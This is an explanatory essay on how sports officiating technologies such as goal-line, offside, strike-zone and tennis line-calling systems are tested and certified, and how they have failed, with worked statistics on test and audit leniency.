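- They rolled a ball slowly across the line by hand, on a pair of rods called a sled. The system had to be right 90% of the time, with a tolerance of 3 cm on either side of the line.
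- They fired balls at a wall the size of a goalkeeper, with dummies blocking the view. The pass mark was again 90%, with a tolerance of 3 cm on one side of the line and 5 cm on the other.

The testers moved the wall back in steps, from in front of the line to behind it, so that some balls briefly crossed the line completely and others fell just short. Their reference standard was high-speed video at 2,000 pictures a second, according to a FIFA article republished by the Oceania Football Confederation. Video suits this test well because a ball has to stop before it can bounce back, so it is slowest and easiest to measure when it is furthest over the line.

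The tolerances were looser than those in tennis, where the ITF's published rules allowed no single reading to be more than 10 mm off. Even so, six of the eight systems failed. The two that passed were Hawk-Eye, which used cameras, and GoalRef, which detected coils inside the ball as it crossed a magnetic field. A second phase added more shots, bad weather, people near the posts and a second ball outside the line. Two of the testers told Thomas that they had watched between 3,000 and 4,000 shots by June 2012.

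FIFA also requires checks after it approves a system, and these guard against the kind of decline that MIT's engineers worried about in cricket. Testers examine every stadium's installation, and the certificate lasts 12 months, according to FIFA's *Goal-Line Technology Implementation*. The supplier must report any change, and FIFA decides how much of the system to retest. Before each match, the referee checks that the system works and must reject it if it fails.

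These checks still leave room for mistakes. Power Systems Design reported that before the 2014 World Cup, the GoalControl camera system had to judge around 2,400 incidents correctly across 12 stadiums, or about 200 per stadium. A system that gets 200 out of 200 right could still be wrong on up to about 1.5% of similar cases. In the 2017–18 season, the French league suspended GoalControl after several errors in the quarter-finals of the league's cup. The system had failed to signal a goal for Paris Saint-Germain, which a video official then awarded.

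### The missed goal at Villa Park

On 17 June 2020, Aston Villa's goalkeeper, Orjan Nyland, fumbled a free kick from Sheffield United and carried the ball over his own line. The referee's watch did not react, and he gave no goal. The match finished 0–0. "I think the goalkeeper was in the Holte End when he caught it," said Sheffield United's manager, Chris Wilder, in BBC's *Hawk-Eye apologises after goalline technology error denies Sheffield United*. (The Holte End is the stand behind the goal.)

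Hawk-Eye apologised and accepted that the ball had crossed the line. In its explanation, given in the Premier League's *MW30 VAR review* (2020), the company said that the goalpost, a defender and Nyland had hidden the ball from all seven cameras, and that it had never seen so much obstruction in more than 9,000 matches. The system had passed its pre-match check and was working throughout.

By the time the league chose the system in 2013, Hawk-Eye had claimed that at least one of its cameras would have seen the ball in every goal-line incident to date, according to Imaging and Machine Vision Europe. The BBC's *Goal-line technology* also quotes the company as saying that no broadcast replay could disprove its decisions, but the replay at Villa Park disproved one.

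The tests did include hidden balls. The 2011 rules call for dummies in front of the wall, and Inside World Football's *Hawk-Eye put through its paces in goal-line technology experiment* (2012) describes testers moving dummies along the goal line at Southampton. *About Goal Line Technology*, by Labosport, an institute that tests stadium installations, says its annual tests include goals with a restricted view. But a ball that bounces off a wall soon comes back into view, while a goalkeeper who stumbles behind a post holding the ball can keep it hidden. Testers who fire balls from a cannon are unlikely to recreate that by accident. GoalRef's magnetic field would not have needed a view of the ball, although it could have had other problems, such as interference.

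Most matches have no goal-line dispute, so the technology's one failure in 9,000 matches is better measured against the number of disputes. In their book on refereeing technology, Collins, Robert Evans and Christopher Higgins counted about 11 disputed goals in three Premier League seasons (1,140 matches) that the technology might have affected. At that rate, which may differ in other leagues, 9,000 matches would produce about 87 disputes. One failure in 87 is still good, but much less impressive than one in 9,000.

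The signal's design made the failure worse, because the watch buzzes for a goal and otherwise does nothing. The referee could not tell whether the ball had not crossed the line or the cameras could not see it. In cricket, by contrast, an official can report that the evidence is inconclusive. Hawk-Eye's software could perhaps have sent a separate warning if it lost the ball close to the line and did not find it again within a second or two.

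The video assistant referee (VAR), an official who watches replays during the match, was also allowed to check for a goal and could have stepped in. The organisation that manages the referees said the VAR chose not to intervene because the on-field officials had received no signal and the situation was unique. Replay review was meant to catch this kind of mistake, but the absence of a signal apparently carried more weight.

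A wrong signal can also lead a referee to reverse a correct decision. Populous' *Rise of the Machines* (2023) describes a Gaelic football semi-final in 2022 in which the referee correctly awarded a point, changed his mind when Hawk-Eye showed a miss, and gave the point back after a video review. The organisers switched Hawk-Eye off at half-time.

### Which mistakes get a machine

Collins, Evans and Higgins counted well over 300 possible mistakes in decisions about penalties, offside and sendings-off that could have affected goals, compared with 11 goal-line disputes. They concluded that football had spent its money on one of its rarest problems. Most of the 300 depended on matters that no existing instrument can measure, such as whether a player meant to foul an opponent.

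The goal-line figure is more reliable than the penalty figure. People who watch a replay nearly always agree on whether a ball crossed the line, but they often disagree about penalties, so other researchers might have counted 200 penalty mistakes or 400. A goal-line mistake also changes the score by a whole goal, whereas a team wrongly denied a penalty might have missed it. Neither point comes close to offsetting a ratio of 27 to one.

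The case is weaker for the researchers' further conclusion, reported by Cardiff University, that different teams would have won the league and been relegated without the mistakes. A goal changes how both teams play for the rest of the match, so nobody can work out what the final score would have been by adding the missing goals to the actual score.

By that count, football automated the decision that was easiest to define, even though others went wrong far more often. The same researchers also objected to a decision that was probably right. In January 2019, a Manchester City player cleared the ball from his own goal line against Liverpool, and the technology measured it as 11.2 mm short of fully crossing. If the technology's errors followed the bell curve used earlier for tennis, with a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, the decision was more than 99% likely to be correct. Collins, a declared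 Liverpool supporter, argued that the replay looked like a goal and that it would have counted as one in any match without the technology. He also doubted that a painted line and a goal frame stay accurately positioned to within a centimetre during a match, which would make the definitional uncertainty nearly as large as the margin.

The rule has always required the whole ball to cross the goal line, so City had a good case. But until 2012 nobody could apply that rule with centimetre precision, and supporters had learned to recognise a goal by how it looked.

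### Where does an arm begin?

After the match at Villa Park, Wilder also complained that he had waited in the rain at Tottenham earlier in the season while officials decided that the big toe of one of his players, John Lundstram, was offside.

The offside rule stops attackers from waiting near the opponents' goal for a pass. Roughly, an attacker in the opponents' half is in an offside position if any part of the head, body or feet is nearer the goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender. The last defender is usually the goalkeeper. Officials judge the attacker's position at the moment a teammate plays the ball, and penalise the attacker only if he or she then gets involved in play.

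Hands and arms don't count when judging offside, and the Laws of the Game, football's rulebook, put the start of the arm level with the bottom of the armpit. They also specify that offside is judged at the first moment a teammate touches the ball. A foot stays on the ball for roughly a hundredth of a second during a kick. If an attacker and a defender are moving in opposite directions at a combined 10 metres a second, the distance between them changes by about 10 cm in that time. Using the last moment of contact instead could therefore reverse a close decision, although an assistant referee could never have seen the difference.

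At first, VARs used lines drawn on a broadcast picture. Peter Irwin of Hawk-Eye told Populous that "a hundred different people could all put that line in a different place". FIFA found that the most common sources of error were the slope of the pitch, distortion from the camera's angle, players blocking the view and the difficulty of following individual body parts.

Semi-automated offside technology, which FIFA used at the 2022 World Cup, replaces most of the drawing. According to FIFA, 12 cameras under the stadium roof track the ball and up to 29 points on each player's body 50 times a second. A motion sensor inside the ball sends data 500 times a second to show when somebody kicks it. The software compares the players' positions at that moment and alerts the video officials if an attacker was offside. They check the result and inform the referee, who makes the final decision.

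### Twenty centimetres between frames

At 50 frames a second, frames are 20 milliseconds apart, so the gap between two players moving apart at 10 metres a second grows by 20 cm from one frame to the next. If the software used the frame nearest the kick, that frame could be up to 10 milliseconds early or late, and the measured gap could be wrong by up to 10 cm, about the width of a boot.

The ball sensor solves most of this problem. It takes 500 readings a second, so the nearest one is at most 1 millisecond from the kick, or 1 cm at the same speed. The kick usually falls between two camera frames, but the software can estimate the players' positions at that moment from the frames on either side. If it assumes a body part moves at a steady speed between frames, the largest error is *aT*²/8, where *a* is the acceleration and *T* is the time between frames. For a foot accelerating at 100 metres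 per second per second, about ten times the acceleration of a falling object, this is 5 mm.

So the system can be much more precise than you would expect from its frame rate, just as tennis cameras can locate a bounce that falls between two frames. The larger errors probably come from locating the body. The tracked points on an ankle or shoulder aren't at the player's edge, so the software has to infer where the toe or the outline of the shoulder is.

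Suppose the measured positions of the attacker and the defender each have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and timing adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the distance between the players is √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3 cm. An attacker shown 1 cm offside would have about a 63% chance of really being offside, and one shown 5 cm offside about a 95% chance. These inputs are invented, but they show why the accuracy of offside decisions can't be inferred from the accuracy of limb tracking alone.

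Offside has one advantage over tennis, which is that a calibration mistake that moves both players 3 cm in the same direction doesn't change the gap between them. In tennis, such a mistake moves the ball but not the line on the system's map.

### Checking the offside machine

According to FIFA's *VOL Testing Process*, a system that uses the older method of drawing lines must pass tests at two stadiums. Testers first use flat markers to check whether the system can place a line correctly anywhere on the pitch, then repeat the test with three-dimensional markers. They measure both accuracy and repeatability.

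For semi-automated systems, FIFA requires tests of the individual components, including the ball tracking and the offside lines. The *Offside Technology Test Manual* also describes staged offside scenarios, in which testers compare the system's answers with known true positions and check whether it detects the kick and raises an alert by itself. These scenarios are useful because components that pass their individual tests can still produce a bad decision together, for example if the clocks in the ball and the cameras are out of sync.

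Moving players require a different reference. In September 2021, testers from Victoria University in Australia compared Hawk-Eye's 12-camera player tracking with Vicon, a motion-capture system, at a stadium in Seville. The test report published by FIFA lists sprints, a running circuit, and small games with two and five players a side. These are more realistic than markers on a pitch, but a five-a-side game has fewer players blocking the cameras' view than a corner kick does.

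According to a FIFA announcement carried by PhoneWorld, MIT's Sports Lab analysed data from the trials and Victoria University verified the limb tracking. Both are independent of Hawk-Eye, but FIFA organised the work and wanted to use the system.

After each decision, stadium screens and broadcasters can show an animation of the players. The animation uses the same data as the decision, as Hawk-Eye's graphic does in tennis, so it can't show whether the call was accurate. Victoria University's *VU research features in new World Cup offside technology* is therefore wrong to say that it lets spectators "see the accuracy of the call". Spectators can see which body part decided the call, and they could notice a gross error, such as the choice of the wrong defender.

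### How close is too close?

A league can add a margin in the attacker's favour. From the 2021–22 season, the Premier League drew thicker lines and treated an attacker as onside if the two players' lines overlapped. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 cm, a system without a margin would wrongly give offside half the time when the attacker was exactly level. A margin of 5 cm would reduce that to about 5%. But it would also treat more attackers who were slightly offside as onside, and people could still argue about calls near the boundary, which would be just as sharp but 5 cm further forward.

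At the 2026 World Cup, FIFA treated clear offsides differently from close ones. Refereeing World (2026) describes a 16-camera system that alerted the on-field officials directly, in real time, when an offside was clear. Previously, play could continue for some time before officials stopped it, and players risked injury in an attack that would not count. The alerts are a sensible use of the system because its errors are small compared with a clear offside. Somebody still has to choose how far offside a player must be for the offside to count as clear.

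The ball sensor also decided a goal at the tournament. Sweden's Mattias Svanberg scored against Tunisia in June, but the assistant referee flagged him offside. According to Etzioni, the sensor had registered a faint flick off Svanberg's teammate Alexander Isak that the cameras missed. Officials therefore had to judge Svanberg's position at the moment of the flick, and the goal stood because he was onside by then.

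If Isak did touch the ball, the decision was right under the rule. But it depended on a touch that neither the officials nor the cameras had detected, so the sensor could not be checked in the usual way. Testers could check it with planted cases instead, by brushing the ball lightly or letting it pass very close to a player without contact, and counting how often the sensor missed a real touch or reported a false one.

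Greater precision doesn't answer Wilder's complaint about the toe, because he wasn't disputing the measurement. The offside rule exists to stop attackers from gaining an advantage, and a toe 2 cm too far forward gives them almost none. A perfectly accurate system would disallow more of these goals than an assistant referee who couldn't see the toe.

### A strike zone made from a batter's height

In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball to a batter, who tries to hit it. If the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls a "strike" when the pitch passes through the strike zone and a "ball" when it misses. Under the traditional rule, the zone is the space above home plate, a five-sided slab 17 inches wide. It runs from the hollow below the batter's kneecap up to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, measured as the batter prepares to swing.

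Hawk-Eye can track a pitch, but it can't apply this zone until somebody defines exactly where the top of a moving batter's trousers is. Populous reported in 2023 that baseball was using a robotic umpire at the top level of the minor leagues, and that the major leagues might follow as soon as 2024. Major League Baseball instead introduced a challenge system in 2026. Umpires still call every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can ask for a check. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed.

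The system replaces the traditional zone with an upright rectangle at the middle of the plate. The rectangle is as wide as the plate and extends from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's measured height. For a batter 6 feet tall, that is 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground.

This changes the rule in at least two ways. Crouching lowers a batter's shoulders and so shrinks the traditional zone, but it doesn't change the rectangle. The rectangle also has no depth. A curving pitch falling at 10 degrees drops 1.5 inches between the front of the plate and the middle, so it can pass through the bottom of the traditional zone at the front and then go under the rectangle. That pitch is a strike under the traditional rule but a ball under the new system.

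In practice, umpires had called neither shape. Their zone tended to have rounded corners, and they were more generous to the pitcher in some situations than in others. When a challenge overturns a call, the umpire may have misjudged where the ball went, or may have judged it correctly against a different zone. Even an umpire who applied the traditional rule perfectly would lose some challenges, so we can't tell from the overturn rate alone how often each of these happens.

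The economist Daniel Martin, one of Almog's co-authors, told Communications of the ACM that Hawk-Eye was "incredibly accurate" in baseball. That may well be true of its tracking, but better cameras can't determine whether the top of the strike zone should be at 53.5% of a batter's height or 52%, because that number is a choice about how difficult it should be to hit.

An article by a decision researcher in Stuff South Africa, written after the 2026 World Cup, argues that technology moves subjective judgement out of the referee's eyes and into rules and thresholds. The armpit, the first contact with the ball and the 53.5% are all examples. Once officials have settled them, testers can measure how well a machine applies the definition, but they need different evidence to find out whether it is a good one. For instance, baseball could show players and umpires recordings of pitches near the edges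 of the rectangle, without the verdict, and ask which should be strikes. (Developers who reduce "helpful" to a checklist for an LLM judge need a similar check.)

If the players' and umpires' answers differed from the rectangle in a consistent way, the league could change the percentages. If the answers differed mainly from one another, no percentages would satisfy everyone, but the league might still prefer the rectangle because the pitcher and batter can both know where it is before the pitch.

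## Tennis without line judges, 2017 to 2026: certification, failures and clay marks

Major League Baseball kept its umpires in 2026 and let players challenge their calls, much as tennis had done 20 years earlier. By 2026, most of professional tennis had stopped using line judges. RNZ (2025) reports that electronic calling of every ball began as an experiment at a men's event in Milan in 2017 and spread during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Australian Open dropped its line judges in 2021, the US Open soon did the same, and Wimbledon followed in 2025. The men's tour has used electronic calling at all its events since the start of the 2025 season. Roland Garros (the French Open) is the only Grand Slam tournament that still has line judges.

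Under the challenge system, people made every call and the machine reviewed a few of them. The machine now calls every bounce, about 680 in an average men's match, and players at Wimbledon can no longer challenge. The ITF also wants an "out" call about 0.15 seconds after the bounce, whereas a challenge took at least five seconds.

### From the ball cannon to a live tournament

The ITF's January 2026 manual classes systems as Gold, Silver or Bronze. A joint committee of the ITF, the two professional tours and the four Grand Slam tournaments decides which systems get Gold, and the ITF alone decides which get Silver and Bronze. The supplier pays for the tests, including $8,800 plus expenses for a Gold test at a live tournament.

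The process starts with paperwork. The supplier explains how the system works, including what it does when a player blocks the view of the ball or when the ball slides. The supplier can also report its own error figures, but the ITF accepts these in place of a test only in exceptional circumstances. Testing for Gold on hard courts then has four rounds:

1. Examiners run an accuracy test, usually with a ball cannon, and measure each bounce with high-speed cameras. Players then hit balls close to the lines on request and act out particular situations, which the ITF calls choreographed play.
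2. Examiners repeat the accuracy test, and the system runs for two or three days of ordinary matches, including doubles.
3. After a third accuracy test, the system spends three or four days in a shadow test at a tournament.
4. Officials use the system for real decisions at a tournament, with line judges and a review system as backup if it is calling every ball. The supplier also hands over data from four or five matches at each of two events for an audit.

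Each round of tests is more realistic than the last, but the examiners know less about where the balls landed. In the accuracy test, they know each landing point to the nearest millimetre, although a cannon may have fired the ball from a few metres away. In the live test, players hit the balls under pressure, but the examiners may have only video from one end of the court to check the system's calls against. Repeating the accuracy test partly makes up for this, because it shows whether the system stays accurate when technicians install it somewhere else. A Gold candidate must go through these rounds at two or more venues.

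After each round, the supplier must find the cause of any problem and show that the fix works, though the committee can let a system move on while this work continues. A system that fails must normally wait three months before another attempt, and longer if it fails again. This makes it harder for a mediocre system to pass by luck through repeated attempts.

A system that has passed on hard courts needs only one more accuracy test for grass, but clay requires several stages. An accuracy test and at least two days of matches qualify the system for reviews on clay. To call every ball, it must also pass an audit of matches from two red-clay events, run in shadow at a tournament, and then make live calls at another with line judges as backup.

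The ITF's *Classified Electronic Line Calling Systems* lists four systems with Gold classification on all three surfaces, for both reviews and real-time calls. The makers are Hawk-Eye, Foxtenn, IMG Arena and Bolt6. The public list doesn't include error figures, which Collins and Evans asked for in 2008.

*Validation of spatiotemporal tennis ball trajectory tracking technology*, a peer-reviewed paper, appeared in an engineering journal in October 2025. Its abstract describes line calling as the most direct application of ball tracking and also mentions match analysis. Someone studying how deep a player hits the ball can tolerate an error of 2 cm, but an error of that size on a close ball can change the call. Validating a line-calling system therefore requires measurements of bounces near the lines, not just an average error over whole trajectories.

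### What each class may get wrong

A Gold system must correctly call every ball that lands within 100 mm of the line's outside edge, with a tolerance of 5 mm. Its average error can be no more than 5 mm on any one line, and its error on any single ball no more than 10 mm. A system that calls every ball can miss or get wrong at most one call per 12 hours of operation, and a review system at most one per 120 hours.

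The limits on accuracy are almost the same as those Collins and Evans reproduced in 2008, although the cameras have improved a lot since then. The main difference is that the test now covers balls up to 100 mm out instead of 50 mm. The ITF could probably test a tighter limit, such as 3 mm, because it put the uncertainty of its own measurements at ±0.9 mm in 2004.

The other two classes are far less demanding. This table compares them with the officials in Almog and colleagues' records from before players could challenge calls.

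| | Correct calls close to the line | Correct calls farther away | Missed or wrong calls in real-time use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 100%, with a 5 mm tolerance | 100% | 1 per 12 hours |
| Silver | 80% | 95% | 1 per 6 hours |
| Bronze | 75% on long lines, 65% on cross lines | 85% | 1 per 4 hours |
| Officials | 67–68% | 91–92% | not comparable |

For the machines, "close" means within 25 mm of the edge, and "farther away" means 25 to 100 mm from it. For the officials, the cutoff between the two is 20 mm. "Long lines" run the length of the court, and "cross lines" are the baselines and service lines. Mather found that cross lines are harder for people to judge too.

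So a system that barely earns Bronze is about as accurate as a professional line judge on the closest balls, and less accurate on the rest. Such a system could still be useful at a small tournament where the players would otherwise call their own lines. But someone who hears that a tournament uses ITF-classified line calling might well expect it to be more accurate than that.

### Thirty shots before play begins

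Even after a system has earned its class, a tournament organiser or the joint committee can ask for an accuracy test, usually held before play begins. The supplier runs the test, but a review official chooses the places on the court and makes sure the results are reported accurately. The operators of the high-speed camera and the line-calling system should have no direct contact with each other, presumably so that neither can adjust a reading to match the other.

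The shots usually land at 80 to 120 km/h and at an angle of 15 to 20 degrees. They are reasonably similar to shots in an ordinary rally, but they provide little evidence about accuracy on a serve at 200 km/h.

After ten shots at each of three places, the official calculates an Accuracy Score. If *A* is the average error in millimetres, *T* is the number of readings more than 10 mm off, *W* is the number of wrong calls outside the 5 mm tolerance, and *n* is the number of shots, then

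score = 10 × (*A* + *T* + *W*) / √*n*.

A Gold system passes if its score is below 10. Otherwise, it is tested on 10 to 15 more shots at a fourth location, and it fails if its score is still 10 or more.

Suppose 30 shots have an average error of 3 mm, with two readings more than 10 mm off and one wrong call. The score is 10 × (3 + 2 + 1) / √30 = 10.95, so the test continues. If the next ten shots have the same average error, with no readings more than 10 mm off and no wrong calls, the score falls to 10 × 6 / √40 = 9.49, and the system passes.

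This is surprisingly lenient. The system had two readings that broke the 10 mm limit and a wrong call that the tolerance didn't excuse, and either fault should have ruled out Gold in the original evaluation. If that call had been right, the system would have scored 9.13 and wouldn't have needed the extra shots. A system with an average error of 5.4 mm and no other faults would also pass, with a score of 9.86. The ITF may not want to lose a system on the morning of a tournament because of one or two strange readings, but a small test with looser limits will miss a lot of real deterioration.

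The formula also, oddly, treats a wrong call as no worse than an extra millimetre of average error. Shots are added only after a failing score, so they give a bad system another chance to pass by luck without putting any earlier pass at risk. If the system in the example really goes wrong on two or three balls in every 30, it has a 35% to 50% chance of getting through the next ten without going wrong again.

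### Auditing two matches

The accuracy test is short and uses a ball cannon, without players who could block the cameras' view, so the ITF also audits recorded matches. The supplier provides a file listing the time, position and verdict for every bounce, along with synchronised video from one end of the court. Auditors count the bounces the system missed and the calls it got wrong.

Evaluators first check a Gold system in two matches. The system passes if they find no faults and fails if they find two or more. If they find one, they check two more matches, and the system fails if they find another fault.

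If matches last two hours and faults occur at random, a system with four times the Gold limit of one fault per 12 hours would have about a 36% chance of passing. It would average one fault every three hours, or 1.33 in the first two matches. Its chance of having none in those matches, and so passing, is *e*^(−1.33), or 26.4%. Its chance of having exactly one is 35.1%, and it would then have to get through two more matches without a fault, which again has a 26.4% chance. Its overall chance of passing is therefore 0.264 + 0.351 × 0.264, or about 0.36.

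| True rate of faults | Chance of passing one audit |
|---|---|
| 1 per 12 hours (the limit) | 89% |
| 1 per 6 hours | 69% |
| 1 per 3 hours | 36% |
| 1 per 72 minutes | 4% |

Repeated audits would be much more likely to catch a bad system. The system with four times the permitted fault rate has less than a 5% chance of passing three in a row. A longer audit would also work. The ITF applies its limit over at least 120 hours of operation. In 120 hours, this system would average 40 faults, when only ten are permitted. But 120 hours is about 60 matches, and someone would have to compare tens of thousands of bounces with the video.

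Auditors also count a call as wrong only if it was clearly wrong. The ITF allows a Gold system about one fault in six two-hour matches, while officials made about three mistakes per match in the tournaments with challenges that Almog and colleagues studied. These rates can't be compared directly, because an auditor watching video from the end of the court would have missed many of the officials' mistakes.

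The accuracy test can detect errors of a few millimetres and the audit can detect large ones, but some errors could escape both. For example, a system might place the ball 2 cm too far in whenever a doubles player blocked one of its cameras. A cannon test might never reproduce this, and an auditor watching from behind the baseline might not be sure enough to call it a mistake.

The supplier can also exclude matches by saying that their data are unavailable or unsuitable, but only before the ITF chooses which matches to audit. This stops a supplier from withdrawing a match because the ITF picked it. But up to half of a tournament's matches can still be left out, and if their data are missing because the tracking went badly, the remaining matches will make the system look better than it was, which is another case of verification bias.

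### Fault logs, strikes and changes

During a tournament, the review official also keeps a log of malfunctions, which add penalty points to the system's total. Software that freezes without stopping play adds 2.5 penalty points, a clearly wrong "out" call adds 10, and a breakdown that stops play for up to 15 minutes adds 20. A fault that gives a point to the wrong player adds 50. A Gold system is allowed two penalty points per match, so its limit for a tournament of 64 matches is 128. It could give two points to the wrong players and stay within that limit, but a third such error would exceed it.

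The log is useful for breakdowns, which people notice, but much less useful for wrong calls, because a call that is wrong by 8 mm usually looks like any other close call.

A system that breaks the limits in an accuracy check, an audit or a log can receive a "strike", but the supplier first has two weeks to show that the cause was outside its control. Three active strikes suspend the system's classification. A system can receive only one strike per tournament, and the supplier can have a strike removed by proving that it has fixed the problem. The ITF makes the record of strikes available to the tours and the Grand Slams, while the public list shows only which systems are still classified.

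The supplier must also report any change that might affect performance, such as moving the cameras or substantially revising the software. It normally has to do this at least two weeks before using the change in a tournament, with evidence of the effect, and the ITF or the joint committee can repeat some or all of the tests. This is one of the most sensible rules in the manual, because otherwise a certificate could outlive the system that earned it. (AI monitors will need a similar rule, since developers replace models far more often than tournaments replace cameras.)

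### Switched off on Centre Court

An automated line-calling system can fail without measuring anything wrongly, as happened at Wimbledon in 2025, the tournament's first year without line judges. On 6 July, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from leading Sonay Kartal 5–4 in the first set of their fourth-round match. Kartal hit a backhand long, but the system did not call it out. Pavlyuchenkova stopped, and the umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play and made a telephone call. He then announced that the system had been unable to track the point and ordered a replay. Kartal won the replayed point and the game, but Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

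Somebody had switched off the tracking on part of one side of the court. The system missed three calls in that game, and Helwerth made two of them himself without knowing that it was off, according to the BBC's *'Human error'*. Under the rules, he had to make any call that the system missed and replay the point only if he couldn't tell where the ball had landed. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her after the match that he had seen that the ball was out.

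Sally Bolton, the club's chief executive, said the system had worked "optimally" and blamed human error. In KSL's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech that replaced officials* (2025), she explained that operators switch the system off between matches, and someone had accidentally done so during this one. A review official and a Hawk-Eye official should have warned the umpire. The club then changed the system so that operators could no longer switch off the tracking manually.

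Bolton's defence is fair to the tracking software, but players depend on the whole system, including the switch and the people who are supposed to notice when it is off. Line judges could have produced the same failure only if many of them had stopped watching at once.

The missing call was also hard to notice because the system announces only balls that are out, so silence could mean either that the ball was in or that the system had failed. The same ambiguity arose at Villa Park in 2020, when the referee's watch did not buzz for a goal.

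A positive signal for "in" would help umpires notice when the system isn't working. *US Open's new red-light system enhances service fault and out calls* (Dickson, 2026) describes a panel on the umpire's chair that flashes green when a ball lands in but close to the line, and red when one lands out. If a ball lands near the line and neither light comes on, the umpire has a reason to stop play and ask whether the system is working.

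### An unused video

The US Open had the opposite problem in the first round in 2026, when its system called a good ball out. Anna Kalinskaya led Anna Blinkova by a set and was serving at 2–2 and 40–15 when she hit a forehand across the court. EssentiallySports reports that television replays, which nobody on court could see, showed the ball landing comfortably inside the sideline. Kalinskaya protested, but the umpire said the ball was too close to overrule and refused to call a supervisor. Kalinskaya lost the game but won the match.

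The USTA later said that a malfunction had caused the wrong call and that "video review should have been applicable". Sportal.bg's *Технически срив и неизползван видеопреглед белязаха победата на Калинская* reports that the tournament's protocol treated an automatic "out" call as final immediately, which hindered the use of video review.

These two cases involve different kinds of error:

- An error of measurement puts the ball in the wrong place.
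- An error of operation leaves a system switched off, set up for the wrong lines or unable to make its calls heard.
- An error of appeal lets a wrong call stand although somebody has the evidence to correct it.

The failure at Wimbledon was an error of operation, and perhaps also an error of appeal if Helwerth did see the ball land out. Kalinskaya lost her point through an error of appeal, but it is less clear what went wrong first. In its statement, the USTA mentioned a malfunction but did not give its cause. The tracking may have put the ball in the wrong place, or the fault may have occurred between the tracking and the loudspeaker.

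Each kind of error needs its own test. The ITF can find measurement errors with its cannon and cameras, and operating errors through its fault log. Neither method would show whether an umpire knows when to ask for video. A tournament could test this by staging a wrong call in a rehearsal, without telling the umpire which call will be wrong, and seeing whether the officials correct it.

When an umpire and the machine disagree about a close ball, the umpire is probably the one who is wrong, so it makes sense for umpires to be reluctant to overrule it. In six matches of the kind that Almog and colleagues studied, about 145 balls land within 100 mm of a line. If chair umpires misjudged these balls as often as officials did in that study, they would be wrong about roughly 18 of them. A system at the Gold limit would have about one fault over the same six matches. Video can show whether the umpire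 or the machine made the error, but it has to be footage of the real bounce, because Hawk-Eye's graphic would only repeat the reading in dispute.

### When the mark and the machine disagree

On clay, the ball leaves a mark that players can inspect for themselves. For decades umpires settled disputes by looking at the mark, but tournaments that use electronic calling no longer accept it as evidence.

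In Madrid in 2025, Alexander Zverev thought a shot by Alejandro Davidovich Fokina had landed out, but the system called it in. He photographed the mark with his phone and received a code violation. He said he could accept an error of one or two millimetres, but that "four, five centimeters is not normal" (RecentlyHeard, 2026). At the same tournament a year later, Elena Rybakina disputed the call on a serve by Zheng Qinwen. "This is not a joke. The system is wrong," she told the umpire, and afterwards she called it a stolen point.

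The men's tour, the ATP, said it knew of no defect in the system in Zverev's match. It had already paid for a video, made in consultation with the women's tour, to explain to players why marks can mislead. A mark depends on the weather, the path of the ball and the amount of loose brick dust, which varies across a court. The ATP gave this variation as one of its reasons for introducing electronic calling on clay.

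A clay mark larger than the true contact area could make an out ball look in, because the mark might reach the line when the ball did not. Zverev and Rybakina complained about the reverse, a ball that the machine called in but whose mark seemed to be out. An oversized mark can't explain that, since the real contact area would have been even smaller.

If the machine was right, part of the mark must have been missing. The ball could have grazed the line where there was little loose clay and left a visible mark only farther on. Hawkins explained the skidding ball at Wimbledon in 2007 in much the same way. But a ball travelling at 80 km/h takes about two milliseconds to cover 4.5 cm, and it spends roughly five milliseconds on the ground. If Zverev's estimate of the distance was right and the ball was moving straight across the line, it would have had to slide for nearly half the bounce without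 leaving a visible mark. That might be possible on a very bare patch. Zverev may also have overestimated the distance or looked at the wrong mark, or the system may have made a large error.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations, which a photograph can't. Testers would fire balls near the lines of a clay court and compare high-speed film of each bounce with the system's reading and the mark. They would need to repeat this with different amounts of loose clay, on dry and damp courts. The ITF's accuracy tests on clay already provide the film and the system's reading, so measuring the marks too should be fairly cheap.

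Players disagree about which evidence to trust, though the WTA suggested in 2025 that most sided with the technology. Taylor Fritz, who did not grow up on clay, finds it hard to stop in the middle of a point to look for a mark. He said he did not care whether the system might miss a call, because "at least it's consistent". This is an argument for reliability rather than accuracy, and it is reasonable if the errors affect both players equally. Aryna Sabalenka preferred the machine because umpires can be unwilling to admit mistakes. She did photograph a mark in Stuttgart in 2025, but she was disputing a line judge's call.

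Arthur Fils wanted the line judges back and complained that the umpire no longer did anything. Some players still rely on the ball marks when they can. In a doubles match, the system called one of Victoria Azarenka's serves long. Her opponents looked at the mark and let her serve again.

Film of the bounce at court level might explain the mark, but broadcasters still show Hawk-Eye's graphic from above instead.

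### Roland Garros keeps its line judges

In September 2025 the French Tennis Federation announced that Roland Garros would use line judges again in 2026. Its president, Gilles Moretton, said France trained the best officials on the tour and wanted to keep them for as long as possible. But he also said "the players are driving the train", and suggested that the federation would have to reconsider if they unanimously refused to play without electronic line calling (LaPresse, *Tennis Roland Garros line judges to remain in place until 2026*, 2025). The organisers also believed that people were still more reliable than electronic systems on clay (SuperSport, *Roland Garros to keep line judges for 2026 tournament*, 2025).

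Moretton has warned of an error rate of up to 10%, according to EssentiallySports (2026). He can't have meant 10% of all bounces, because that would be 68 wrong calls in an average men's match. The figure is more plausible for balls within 20 mm of a line, where an average error of 3.6 mm would produce about 9% wrong calls. But the officials in Almog and colleagues' study got about a third of balls that close wrong. Officials on clay may do better because they can also look at the mark, so a fair comparison would need their error rate.

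The argument became harder to avoid on 31 May 2026, when Casper Ruud had a set point against João Fonseca in a second-set tiebreak and Fonseca hit a ball close to the baseline. Accounts differ on whether the line judge called it in or out, but the umpire, Louise Engzell, inspected the mark. "I don't see a space," she said, meaning that the mark reached the line, and Fonseca won the point. Hawk-Eye's television graphic then showed the ball out. Fonseca won the set and the match, although Tennis Now's *Mauresmo* reports that Fonseca also seemed to lose a set point to a bad call.

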